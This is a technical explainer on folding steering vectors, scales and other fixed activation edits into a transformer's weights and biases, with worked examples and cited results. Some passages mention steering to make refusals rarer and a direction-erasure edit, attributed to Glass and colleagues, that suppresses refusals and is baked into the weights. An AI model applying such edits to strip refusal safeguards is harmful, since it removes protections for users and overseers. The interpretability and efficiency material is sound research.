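# Folding fixed activation edits into a transformer's weights and biases

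## Activation edits, transformer blocks and what folding means

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one, called its hidden state or activation. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and the model predicts the next token from the vector's final value. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by editing these vectors while the model runs. The most common edit adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, at some layer, for example to make answers more truthful or refusals rarer. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes activation steering as a third way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations but leaves the parameters unchanged.

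Some activation edits are so regular that a single change to the stored parameters has exactly the same effect. Engineers call this change folding, merging or baking in. The model can then be stored as an ordinary parameter file and run without steering code. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the arithmetic inside a transformer determines which edits can be folded and which parameter to change.

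### One transformer block

Most of that arithmetic consists of linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector x and returns Wx + b, where W is a stored matrix and b is a stored vector called the bias. (Mathematicians call this map affine, and linear only when b is zero.) *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) points out that this formula covers the query, key, value and output projections of attention as well as the up- and down-projections of the MLP, the other kind of layer in a transformer.

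The residual stream connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum for each token of the token's initial embedding and the output of every layer so far. A layer "reads" from the stream through one linear projection and "writes" to it by adding the result of another.

Take a token t whose residual stream holds the vector h_t. One block of the pre-norm kind, which normalizes the stream before each sublayer, computes the following:

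```
x_t  = N1(h_t)
q_t  = W_Q x_t        k_t = W_K x_t
A_tj = softmax over j ≤ t of (q_t · k_j / √d_k)
o_t  = sum over j ≤ t of A_tj (W_V x_j)
u_t  = h_t + W_O o_t

z_t  = N2(u_t)
m_t  = φ(W_gate z_t) ⊙ (W_up z_t)
next h_t = u_t + W_down m_t
```

The first five lines compute attention. Attention compares token t's query q_t with the keys k_j of the tokens up to and including t, and the resulting weights A_tj set how much of each value vector W_V x_j token t receives; d_k is the dimension of a key. Real models run several such heads in parallel, and many also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The last three lines compute the MLP, where ⊙ denotes coordinatewise multiplication and φ is a nonlinear activation function applied to each coordinate. N1 and N2 are normalization layers, either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which rescale each token's vector by a statistic of that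 vector and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain.

Five of the seven matrices (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate and W_up) take the normalized stream as input and are called readers. The other two, W_O and W_down, add their output to the stream and are called writers. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) also count the token embedding table as a writer because it supplies the first term of the sum that makes up the stream.

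The equations deliberately omit biases. A bias slot is a place in the architecture where a linear layer can store a constant vector, and in Llama-type models W_O and W_down have no bias slots.

### Fixed edits

An activation edit replaces a hidden state h with E(h) during the forward pass. The edit is fixed if E is the same function for every input and token position. The two most important simple kinds are shifts and scales. A shift adds a constant vector, h → h + v, as when a steering vector is applied at every token. A scale multiplies each coordinate by its own constant, h → s ⊙ h. Some methods do both. For example, *DSO* (2025), a method for reducing bias in model outputs, computes h + λ(a ⊙ h + b), which scales h by 1 + λa and then shifts it by λb.

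Both are special cases of the general affine edit

h → Mh + v,

where M is a square matrix. A shift has M = I, the identity matrix, and a scale has the numbers s on the diagonal of M and zeros elsewhere. Erasing a direction also fits the form. If r is a unit vector, then h → h − r(rᵀh) removes whatever part of h points along r, and here M = I − rrᵀ. Glass and colleagues use this edit to suppress refusals.

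The word "fixed" applies to the function E, and the amount added may still vary from token to token. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give a good example. They train a classifier whose score for some concept is quadratic in the activation, xᵀPx + wᵀx plus a constant, with P symmetric, and then push each activation along the gradient of that score:

x → x + α(2Px + w).

The push depends on x, so no single steering vector describes it, but the rule is still affine, with M = I + 2αP and v = αw. Zhu and Khalili also prove that, among twice continuously differentiable scores, only polynomials of degree at most two have an affine gradient step.

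The freedom in M can matter in practice, though the evidence is mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the quadratic edit on Llama-2-7B scored 20.43% on a combined measure of truthful and informative answers. The score fell to 13.47% when Zhu and Khalili replaced the varying shift with its average, a constant shift. But another constant shift, the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, scored 18.82%, so most of the gap comes from a poorly chosen constant vector.

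Folding requires an edit to be the same at every token, because the stored weights are the same at every token. In the block above, for example, W_down multiplies m_t by the same numbers for every t. Suppose an edit E_t varied with position and some new W' and b' reproduced it, so that W'x + b' = E_t(Wx + b) for every x and every t. The left side does not depend on t, so all the E_t must agree on every vector the layer can produce, which contradicts the assumption that the edit varied. An edit limited to some tokens therefore cannot be folded this way, with one small exception at the bottom of the network, where some models store a separate learned vector for each position.

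### What counts as a fold

Write f(θ, input) for the output of the unedited model with parameters θ, and f_E(θ, input) for its output with the edit in place. To fold the edit is to find new parameters θ' such that

f(θ', input) = f_E(θ, input) for every input.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines merging as an equality between two functions. Two models can have the same benchmark score, or agree on a thousand test prompts, and still be different functions. An exact fold is one that meets this definition, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

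For an affine edit next to a linear layer, the new parameters come from multiplying out the brackets. Zhu and Khalili give both cases. If the edit acts on the layer's output,

M(Wx + b) + v = (MW)x + (Mb + v),

so W' = MW and b' = Mb + v. If it acts on the layer's input,

W(Mx + v) + b = (WM)x + (Wv + b),

so W' = WM and b' = Wv + b. The second case carries a condition that the formula hides: every other layer that takes the same input needs the same treatment, or the edit reaches only some of its destinations.

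This algebra is older than steering. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer for image-recognition networks that subtracts a mean μ from each channel, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned γ and adds a learned β. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others in its batch, and no fixed weights could reproduce that. At inference Ioffe and Szegedy use averages collected from training data instead. Now μ and σ are constants. Placed after a convolution, which is a linear layer applied across an image, the whole step is an affine edit of the convolution's output:

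γ(Wx + b − μ)/σ + β.

Collecting terms gives the folded parameters,

W' = γW/σ and b' = γ(b − μ)/σ + β,

with the factor γ/σ multiplying all the weights of its own output channel. Pratusevich (2018), in *Deep Learning Approximation*, calls the result exact up to floating-point error and recommends the step for every network before it goes into production. Besides the arithmetic, it saves memory traffic: *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes that the normalization operation disappears from the network entirely. One detail is easy to miss. The layer really divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) keeps it in the formulas. A fold that leaves ε out is slightly wrong.

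The trick applies only partly to a transformer's normalization layers, because they compute their statistics from each token's vector and so have no constant μ and σ to fold.

### Three outcomes

Batch normalization also shows why the bias needs separate attention. Ioffe and Szegedy drop the convolution's own bias because subtracting the mean would cancel it and β serves the same purpose. With b = 0, the formula for b' gives β − γμ/σ, which is rarely zero, so the folded convolution needs a bias that the original did not have.

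Steering that adds a fixed vector v to every output can be folded into a bias but not into a weight matrix. A matrix sends the zero vector to zero, so no change to W alone can add the same v for every possible x. Glass and colleagues' statement that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights" is therefore consistent with Xu and colleagues' treatment of a steering vector as purely a change to a bias, b → b + mv, where m sets the strength. Three of the five models that Glass and colleagues edited are Llama models, whose writer matrices have no bias.

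So an attempt to fold an edit can end in three ways.

The best outcome is an exact fold into parameters the model already has. This is possible when the edit erases a direction r from the residual stream at every layer. Glass and colleagues replace each matrix W that writes to the stream, including the embedding table, with (I − rrᵀ)W, which has the same shape as W. No term added to the stream then has a component along r, so neither does their sum.

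An edit may instead fold exactly but need a new bias term, the standard example being a shift in a bias-free model. Li and colleagues observe that the extra bias adds almost no overhead at inference but changes the architecture, and software written for the original may have no place for it. Elhage and colleagues mention that a model can do without biases if the hidden state gets an extra coordinate that always equals one and a column of W serves as b. That also changes the architecture, since it makes the hidden state longer.

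All other conversions between activation edits and weight changes are approximate. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a first-order equivalence between changing weights and changing activations, which holds for small changes, and warns that it may fail for large ones. Its steering method trains 0.04% of the parameters and comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. This is a good result, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the two models compute the same function. *First-Order Steering* (2026) works in the opposite direction and turns a trained weight change into a steering vector. The weight change shifts the hidden state by an amount that depends on the input, so the method uses the average shift over a sample of activations, which is the single vector with the smallest mean squared distance from those shifts. This average may be far off for an unusual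 input.

### Local folds and the whole network

All the exact folds in the formulas above are local, meaning that the edit goes into a layer next to it. Under Li and colleagues' test, an edit folds into a layer if the two together compute a function the layer could have computed alone. That function must be linear if the layer has no bias term and affine if it has one.

The residual stream is where the test most often fails. Suppose someone multiplies the stream by M after a single block. The last line of the block becomes

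M(u_t + W_down m_t) = Mu_t + (MW_down)m_t.

The second term folds into W_down, but the first does not, because u_t reaches the sum along the skip path, which has no matrix on it. Zhu and Khalili conclude that such an edit generally has to run as extra code, adding one matrix–vector multiplication per token at each edited layer.

An edit can fail this test and still have an exact fold elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe one for the case where M is a rotation Q, in a model that uses RMSNorm and keeps its embedding table separate from its output matrix. They multiply the embedding table and every writer up to the edited block by Q, which rotates the stream in those blocks. RMSNorm divides a vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change, so the normalized vector is only rotated. They then move the gain of each norm in those blocks into the readers behind it and multiply those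 readers by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation. The early blocks compute what they did before, in rotated coordinates, and the later blocks, whose weights are unchanged, receive Qh as they would under the edit. The fold is exact, but it changes nearly every matrix below the edit.

The normalization step would not preserve a stretch in this way, but that rules out only one construction. The folding rules of Li and colleagues are sufficient conditions, so a fold exists wherever they succeed, but a failure shows only a local obstacle. Whether some quite different setting of all the weights would give the same function is a much harder question, which Li and colleagues list as open. For example, they know of no fold for the low-rank edits of LoReFT, a method that trains small changes to the residual stream at chosen tokens, but they have no proof that none exists.

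## Turning a steering vector into a bias

A shift avoids the obstacle that blocks most matrix edits on the residual stream. Since M is the identity, the skip path needs no change, and the only task left is to find a place for the constant v. Suppose a block's down-projection has a bias b. The block outputs u_t + W_down m_t + b, and steering adds v to that:

(u_t + W_down m_t + b) + v = u_t + W_down m_t + (b + v).

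The right side is the ordinary output of the same block with bias b + v. The equality is exact for every token and input. Later layers receive the edit only through the residual stream, which is identical in both cases, so they compute the same thing as they did with the original activation edit. The fold requires a single vector addition, done once, and subtracting v from the new bias undoes it.

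A bias can replace the runtime edit only under two conditions. The edit must act on every token, including those in the prompt, because a bias does. The sublayer's output, which includes the bias, must also be added to the residual stream unchanged. Some models normalize that output first, which would rescale v along with the rest of it.

Several groups have derived this formula from more general ones. Zhu and Khalili's rule for affine edits reduces to b' = b + αw when the quadratic part of their classifier is zero. *MidSteer* (2026), a method for replacing one concept with another in text and image models, multiplies the output of attention by a matrix A and adds a constant c. Folding in this edit changes the output weights from W_O to AW_O and the bias from b to Ab + c, so only the bias changes when A = I.

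By the same regrouping, adding a constant vector to the MLP's output before it joins the skip path gives the same sum as adding it to the whole stream afterwards. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* favours steering at the later site, partly because MLP outputs made up only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the block outputs in a Llama model. That is a good reason only for edits that depend on the hidden state.

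### Which parameter takes the shift

| Where v enters the stream | Parameter to change | New value |
|---|---|---|
| After a block | bias of that block's W_down | b_down + v |
| Between attention and the MLP | bias of that block's W_O | b_O + v |
| Before the first block | every row e_i of the embedding table | e_i + v |

The first two sites are not interchangeable. If v is added between attention and the MLP, the MLP's input includes it. Putting v in the bias of W_down instead would add it only to the MLP's output.

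At the input, each token looks up one row of the embedding table, so adding v to every row shifts every token. Li, Yang and colleagues require an untied table here. Many models are tied: they reuse the embedding table as the output matrix, which converts the final hidden state x into a score for each vocabulary item. For a shift, though, the tie does little harm. The score of item i becomes

(e_i + v)ᵀx = e_iᵀx + vᵀx,

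and the extra term is the same for every i. The softmax that turns scores into probabilities ignores a constant added to all of them, so the model predicts the same next token with the same probability. The raw scores do change, which matters in a model such as Gemma 2 that caps them with a nonlinear function first. Models that add a learned vector for each position offer a way round the problem, since v can go into every row of the position table instead.

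The vector v can also be folded forward, into the next layer. The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* does this by multiplying v by the next layer's weights and adding the product to that layer's bias. It says the method does not apply to the residual stream. This is true of a forward fold, because a normalization layer sits between the stream and the next layer that reads it, and the skip connection also carries v past that layer. Folding v backward, into the bias of the layer that writes to the stream, avoids both problems.

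### A numerical example

Take a residual stream with two coordinates and a block with

W_down = [2 0; 1 −1], b = (1, 0), and v = (3, −2),

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. Two tokens, A and B, pass through it.

| Quantity | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 4) | (0, −1) |
| m | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| W_down m | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Unedited output, u + W_down m + b | (4, 3) | (1, −2) |
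| Output with v added at runtime | (7, 1) | (4, −4) |
| Output with bias b + v = (4, −2) | (7, 1) | (4, −4) |

The last two rows agree, and they would agree for any other u and m.

### Shifts at several layers

Steering methods often add a different vector after each block. Each vector can be folded into its own block's bias. Once v₁ is in the bias of block 1, block 2 receives exactly the same stream as it did under steering. Adding v₂ to the bias of block 2 then reproduces that block's steered output, and the same reasoning applies to every later block. The vectors can be folded in any order because each one changes a separate parameter.

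Moving v₁ into a later bias to save parameters generally fails. Block 2 normalizes the shifted stream, attends over it and passes it through a nonlinear MLP, so the effect of v₁ on later layers depends on the token. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the change it caused in later hidden states. One layer later, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with a cosine similarity to the average change of at least 0.8. The similarity fell with distance but stayed above 0.3. The changes were also nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at those later layers.

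### Can a weight matrix absorb the shift?

Glass and colleagues only appear to disagree with Xu and colleagues, since a bias can absorb a constant offset but a matrix cannot do so for every possible input. A layer in a real model may never receive some inputs, such as the zero vector, so a matrix might still absorb the offset for the inputs the layer does receive.

A change ΔW to the down-projection reproduces the shift if ΔW m = v for every vector m that reaches the layer. Suppose such a ΔW exists, with v not zero, and define a = ΔWᵀv/‖v‖². Then

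aᵀm = vᵀ(ΔW m)/‖v‖² = vᵀv/‖v‖² = 1

for every m. Conversely, if some vector a satisfies aᵀm = 1 for every m, then ΔW = vaᵀ does the job. So a matrix can absorb the shift exactly when some fixed weighted sum of the layer's inputs is always 1. A feature with a constant nonzero value is the simplest case.

The numerical example shows how easy it is to be fooled. For tokens A and B, the vector a = (−1, 1) gives aᵀm = 1 both times, and the matrix

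ΔW = vaᵀ = [−3 3; 2 −2]

adds exactly (3, −2) to each. Now let a third token arrive with m = (1, 1). Here aᵀm = 0, and the same ΔW adds nothing at all. A test on the first two tokens would have passed. In a real model the hidden layer of an MLP has thousands of coordinates, but far more distinct vectors pass through it, and there is no reason to expect a weighted sum that stays constant across them.

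The embedding table is the exception. As a linear layer, its input is a vector with a 1 in the position of the current token and zeros elsewhere. The entries always sum to 1, so a is the vector of all ones, and adding vaᵀ to the table adds v to every token's embedding. Glass and colleagues' claim that weights cannot absorb a constant offset therefore does not hold for this matrix. But the table can only absorb a shift made at the input, and most steering happens in later layers.

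*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank-one weight change in an image generator as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The change, baᵀ, adds the fixed direction b multiplied by aᵀz, where z is the layer's input. The strength is constant only under the condition above.

The dispute affects which edits people choose to embed. To make answers shorter, Glass and colleagues embed an amplification, h → h + c·r(rᵀh), which strengthens whatever part of h already lies along the unit vector r. They note that this cannot induce a feature that is absent from the hidden state, whereas a shift can. If the model has a bias in the right place, or its software supports adding one, a shift can be embedded too, and people who assume it must stay in runtime code give up that option unnecessarily.

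### Inference-Time Intervention

The bias form predates the disagreement. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifts the outputs of selected attention heads to make LLaMA models answer more truthfully. For each selected head k, the method uses a direction θ_k in the head's low-dimensional output space and the standard deviation σ_k of the head's activations along that direction. It adds ασ_kθ_k to the head's output, where α sets the strength for all heads.

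These shifts occur just before the attention output projection. Divide W_O into slices, one per head, so that slice W_O^k multiplies the output of head k. The attention layer then writes

sum over k of W_O^k(o_t^k + ασ_kθ_k) = W_O o_t + α × (sum over k of σ_k W_O^k θ_k).

The last term does not depend on t, so however many heads the method shifts in a layer, it adds one constant vector to the residual stream, and that vector can serve as the bias of W_O. This is the rule for an edit on a layer's input, b' = Wv + b. The rule's condition on shared inputs holds because W_O is the only layer that takes the head outputs as input.

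Li, Patel and colleagues observe that their method "adds a single constant vector per layer", give the formula for the bias, and propose to "bake" the edit into a model by changing its biases offline. Their formula sets the bias equal to the new vector, which is correct for LLaMA because its output projection originally has no bias. If a model's output projection already has a bias, the vector has to be added to it.

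The heads and directions were chosen using TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 categories. Pairing each question with its true and false reference answers gave 5,918 labelled examples. The method trains a linear classifier on each head's output at the last token to tell true answers from false ones. The best classifier reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out examples, and many did no better than chance. The method shifts only the K heads with the most accurate classifiers. A parameter sweep led to K = 48 and α = 15. The direction θ runs from the mean activation of false answers to the mean of true ones. In a comparison on LLaMA-7B, this direction scored 42.3% and the classifier's weight vector scored 34.8%. A random direction scored 31.2% and the unedited model 30.5%, so the gain does not come from simply disturbing the heads.

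These percentages multiply the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by always answering "I have no comment". Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers. In the best-known result, Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This is the combined score, although the abstract presents it as a gain in truthfulness. The share of truthful answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%.

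The intervention beat supervised fine-tuning but not a prompt containing example questions and answers. With 5% of the questions available to each method, the intervention raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while fine-tuning reached 36.1% and the prompt reached 49.5%. Combining the prompt with the intervention gave 51.4%. The intervention also raised the model's cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48. A folded model is subject to this degradation on every prompt, since the bias is always on.

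The paper links to a folded checkpoint on Hugging Face, an edited LLaMA-2 7B chat model that the account likenneth describes as having the intervention "baked" in. The model card doesn't list α or the number of heads. The experiments on the original LLaMA-7B used α = 15 and 48 heads, but the released model may use other values.

### Training the bias directly

Li, Patel and colleagues computed their vectors from labelled answers. Steering vectors can also be trained directly as biases. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector after each transformer layer, started every vector at zero and kept the original weights fixed. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning on maths problems, rewarding the model when it put the correct answer in a marked box.

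The paper calls the vectors additive biases in the MLPs, but its code wraps the whole layer and adds the vector to the layer's output. Both compute the same function, as the derivation at the start of this section shows. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 vectors have 4,096 numbers each, for a total of about 131,000 trained parameters, or 0.0016% of the model.

The comparison was with reinforcement learning on all the weights. Scores are average percentage accuracies over six maths benchmarks, including MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition papers.

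| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

In six of the seven models, the vectors come within a point of full training. In the seventh, the Llama base model, they recover about 70% of the gain.

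Other tests by the same group were less favourable. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, three of four models trained with vectors alone scored 5 to 7 points lower than with full training. LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to a weight matrix, cut those gaps to between 1 and 2.5 points. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect the vectors did worse because they add the same thing at every token, whereas a LoRA update varies between tokens. But LoRA also trains more parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

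Part of what the vectors teach may be the form of the answer. A base model that scores 0.3% has probably failed to produce answers in the expected form, however well it understands the maths. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* partly supports this. A vector trained only at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half the gap to full training, largely by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the untrained model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. Vectors at earlier layers had more varied effects, and no single layer matched the full set when the model sampled its answers.

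Since the trained vectors are only biases, they can be copied into another model of the same shape. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues tried this within model families. Vectors from Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from the maths version made the instruction-tuned model perform worse than it did without any vectors.

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained steering vectors without using correct answers. Their model answers each problem several times, and answers that match the majority earn the reward. They write the trained vector explicitly as the bias of the MLP's output, and in Qwen2.5-7B the 28 biases contain 100,352 numbers. Training these biases raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.9% to 76.7%, while training all the weights with the same reward reached 77.0%. A LoRA update with the same number of parameters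 as the biases reached 69.3%. The gap between training the biases and training all the weights was larger on the maths-specialized model, at 79.5% against 83.8%.

Training and testing used the same 500 problems, which is normal for this kind of method but makes the scores hard to interpret. Better evidence comes from a separate set of 4,500 problems, where the frozen biases raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 46.3% to 70.9%.

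A constant vector can help with problems that need different answers. Later layers combine it with hidden states that depend on the problem, so its effect on the output varies. If that is the explanation, a constant should work less well when few layers remain above it. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They trained one vector per layer to imitate a model that had undergone reinforcement learning, and on most tasks recovered over 85% of that model's gain. Vectors placed at a single layer did well in the lower and middle parts of the network and poorly near the output. When they let a vector's strength vary with the token, performance improved at all four high layers they tested. An equally large edit without that dependence brought no such improvement. So vectors fail near the output because they are constant, the same property that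 lets them be folded into a bias, and not because they have too few parameters.

Vectors also did badly at imitating teacher models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning. The success of bias-only training may therefore be due as much to how little reinforcement learning changes a model as to the power of biases.

Meral and colleagues report similar results for image generators, but their vectors are harder to fold. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, vectors trained directly on the reward gained slightly more than weight training did, with 104.6% of its improvement in rendering text and 103.6% of its improvement on a measure of human preference. Each vector is the same for every prompt and token, but it changes between the early and late steps of image generation, and between the two passes the model makes at each step, one with the prompt and one without. A single stored bias cannot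 hold all these versions, although using one vector for all steps gave nearly the same gain. The model also multiplies each MLP's output by a gate computed from the step and the prompt before adding it to the stream, so a bias placed in the MLP would reach the stream at a different size for each prompt.

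## Turning a scaling vector into rescaled weights

Folding in a scaling vector changes the layer's weight matrix, whereas a shift changes only a bias. The scaling vector rescales the matrix's rows or columns, depending on whether the edit applies to the layer's output or input.

Both cases follow from the first section's rules for affine edits, with M = diag(s), the diagonal matrix that holds s. If the edit acts on the layer's output,

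s ⊙ (Wx + b) = (diag(s)W)x + s ⊙ b.

Row i of W holds the weights that produce output coordinate i, and the fold multiplies that whole row by s_i. It multiplies entry i of the bias by s_i as well. If the edit multiplies the layer's input instead,

W(s ⊙ x) + b = (W diag(s))x + b.

Column j of W holds the weights that multiply input coordinate j, so the fold multiplies that column by s_j. The bias stays the same because the layer adds it after the scaling.

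Take W = [1 2; 3 4], b = (1, −1), s = (2, 10) and the input x = (1, 1). The unedited layer returns (4, 6).

| | Scale on the output | Scale on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Result with the edit at runtime | (2, 10) ⊙ (4, 6) = (8, 60) | W(2, 10) + b = (23, 45) |
| Folded W | [2 4; 30 40] | [2 20; 6 40] |
| Folded b | (2, −10) | (1, −1) |
| Result from the folded layer | (8, 60) | (23, 45) |

Rescaling the rows but not the bias gives (7, 69) instead of the correct (8, 60). The error is (1 − s) ⊙ b for every input, so it acts as an unintended shift. Mistakes can also happen when software stores the transpose of W and computes xWᵀ, because s must then scale the columns of the stored matrix instead of its rows.

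Folding in a scale never requires adding a bias to a layer that lacks one. If b is zero, s ⊙ b is also zero, so a pure scale on the output of a Llama-type layer folds into existing parameters. Dividing by s undoes the fold unless an entry of s is zero. A zero entry sets a row or column of the weights to zero, and only a copy of the old weights can restore it.

### Scale and shift together

Many edits do both, and the order matters. If the edit scales first and shifts second,

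y = γ ⊙ (Wt + b) + β = (diag(γ)W)t + (γ ⊙ b + β).

If the edit shifts first, the scale also multiplies the shift, and the folded bias is γ ⊙ b + γ ⊙ β. In the example above, with γ = (2, 10) and β = (1, 1), scaling first gives the bias (3, −9) and the output (9, 61), while shifting first gives the bias (4, 0) and the output (10, 70). The folded matrix is the same in both orders, but the biases differ.

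Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use the first form in SSF, a training method they introduced in *Scaling & Shifting Your Features*. They freeze a pretrained image model and insert a trainable γ and β after each operation, including attention, MLP and normalization layers. After training, they fold each pair into the operation before it. They considered computing γ and β from the image, as some earlier methods do. They decided against it partly because the network computing them would probably need a nonlinear function, which would prevent folding.

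The results below are for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. The parameter counts include the new classification layer that each task needs.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all weights trained (%) | Accuracy, SSF (%) | Parameters SSF trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 93.82 | 93.99 | 0.28 million |
| Five fine-grained datasets (birds, flowers, dogs, cars) | 88.54 | 90.72 | 0.39 million |
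| VTAB-1k, 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each | 65.57 | 73.10 | 0.24 million |
| ImageNet-1K | 83.58 | 83.10 | 0.97 million |

The gains of 2.46% and 11.48% in the abstract are relative, and correspond to accuracy differences of 2.2 and 7.5 percentage points on the second and third rows. SSF does best where training images are scarce, and Lian and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning overfits there. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, full fine-tuning is slightly more accurate.

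With m insertions per layer, L layers and vectors of length d, SSF adds mLd parameters during training and none at inference. An adapter, a small extra network between layers, adds as many parameters at inference as in training. SSF can avoid extra parameters at inference because the layers of this vision transformer have biases that can absorb β, which a Llama-type model lacks.

The scale seems to matter a little more than the shift. On CIFAR-100, SSF scored 93.74% with scales alone and 93.49% with shifts alone, but a gap this small could easily change on another dataset. The scales' starting values mattered more. When Lian and colleagues started them around zero, accuracy fell to 90.11% and some runs failed to converge. They fixed this by starting the scales around one, so that the model begins close to its pretrained state.

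### Keys, values and hidden units

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, introduced (IA)³, a method for language models that trains only scales. It learns three vectors in each transformer block, which multiply the keys, the values and the hidden units of the MLP (the numbers between its two linear layers), respectively. The vectors start as all ones, so the model's function is unchanged when training begins.

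In tests on T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, (IA)³ was the only one of ten parameter-efficient methods to beat full fine-tuning. The vectors for the 11-billion-parameter version take up 4.2 megabytes, compared with 41.5 gigabytes for the model.

The keys and values are outputs of linear layers, so their vectors rescale rows:

ℓ_k ⊙ (W_K x) = (diag(ℓ_k)W_K)x and ℓ_v ⊙ (W_V x) = (diag(ℓ_v)W_V)x.

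(Models that rotate their keys or share them between heads bring extra conditions, which belong with the other edits inside attention.) The third vector multiplies the hidden units a, just before the down-projection:

W_down(ℓ_ff ⊙ a) = (W_down diag(ℓ_ff))a.

ℓ_ff scales the input to W_down, so folding it into the weights rescales the columns of W_down. With W_down = [1 2; 3 4], a = (3, 5) and ℓ_ff = (2, 0.5), the edited layer computes W_down(6, 2.5) = (11, 28). Multiplying the original a by the folded matrix [2 1; 6 2] also gives (11, 28). The activation function doesn't affect the folding because it is applied before the scale.

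By the column rule, ℓ_ff can be folded into the weights and leaves no overhead at inference. Liu and colleagues make the same point in section 3.3 of the original (IA)³ paper, where they write that their multiplications "always co-occur with a matrix multiplication", so a model serving a single task can absorb them all permanently with no additional computation. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), a widely used survey, correctly states that the key and value vectors can go into the weights, but wrongly states that ℓ_ff leaves an overhead at inference, and its comparison table lists "+ gating" as the overhead of (IA)³.

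The wording of that section may explain the confusion, because its only formula for the fold is the row rule, ℓ ⊙ Wx = (ℓ ⊙ W)x. Applying this rule to the MLP vector would mean rescaling the matrix before the hidden units, which the activation function prevents in many models. The vector can still be folded into the matrix after the hidden units.

*SynMOE* (2026), which adapts models to programming tasks, contrasts (IA)³ with LoRA on the ground that LoRA updates weight matrices while (IA)³ multiplies activations. That describes how the two methods train, but after folding both are weight changes. Salami, Buzzega and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Merging of Parameter-Efficient Modules for Federated Continual Learning*, write the (IA)³ edit of a linear layer as an addition to its original matrix W₀, which in the notation used here is

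ΔW = diag(ℓ − 1)W₀.

They use this form to combine vectors that different clients trained on their own data. It also shows how (IA)³ updates differ from LoRA updates, which restrict ΔW to a low rank. If W₀ is invertible, the rank of the (IA)³ change equals the number of entries of ℓ that differ from one, so the change can have full rank. But (IA)³ cannot mix rows, since each new row is a multiple of the corresponding old row.

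Liu and colleagues wanted one running model to process a batch in which each example belongs to a different task. Leaving the vectors unfolded allows this because each example can use its own. They calculate that the vectors for 10,000 tasks take about as much disk space as one copy of the model. Storing a folded model for each of those tasks would take 10,000 copies.

### Rescaling that leaves the function unchanged

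Engineers also use these rules to prepare a model for quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits. An 8-bit format has 256 levels, and a simple scheme spreads them evenly between the smallest and largest values in a set of activations. A few extreme coordinates can stretch that range so far that the ordinary ones fall on a handful of levels.

The remedy is to shrink the extreme coordinates and enlarge the matching columns of the next weight matrix:

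Wx = (W diag(s))(x ⊘ s),

where ⊘ denotes coordinatewise division. Nothing changes in exact arithmetic, but the two factors on the right may be easier to round. SmoothQuant is the best-known method of this kind, and it chooses s to even out the ranges of activations and weights. AWQ, which quantizes only the weights, uses the same identity to protect the weights that matter most.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Suppression+*, add a shift. They noticed that extreme coordinates are often lopsided. In OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters, one coordinate ranges from −97 to −58 and another from 5.7 to 43. Each range is less than 40 wide, but together they span 140. The method therefore subtracts a centre z before dividing by s,

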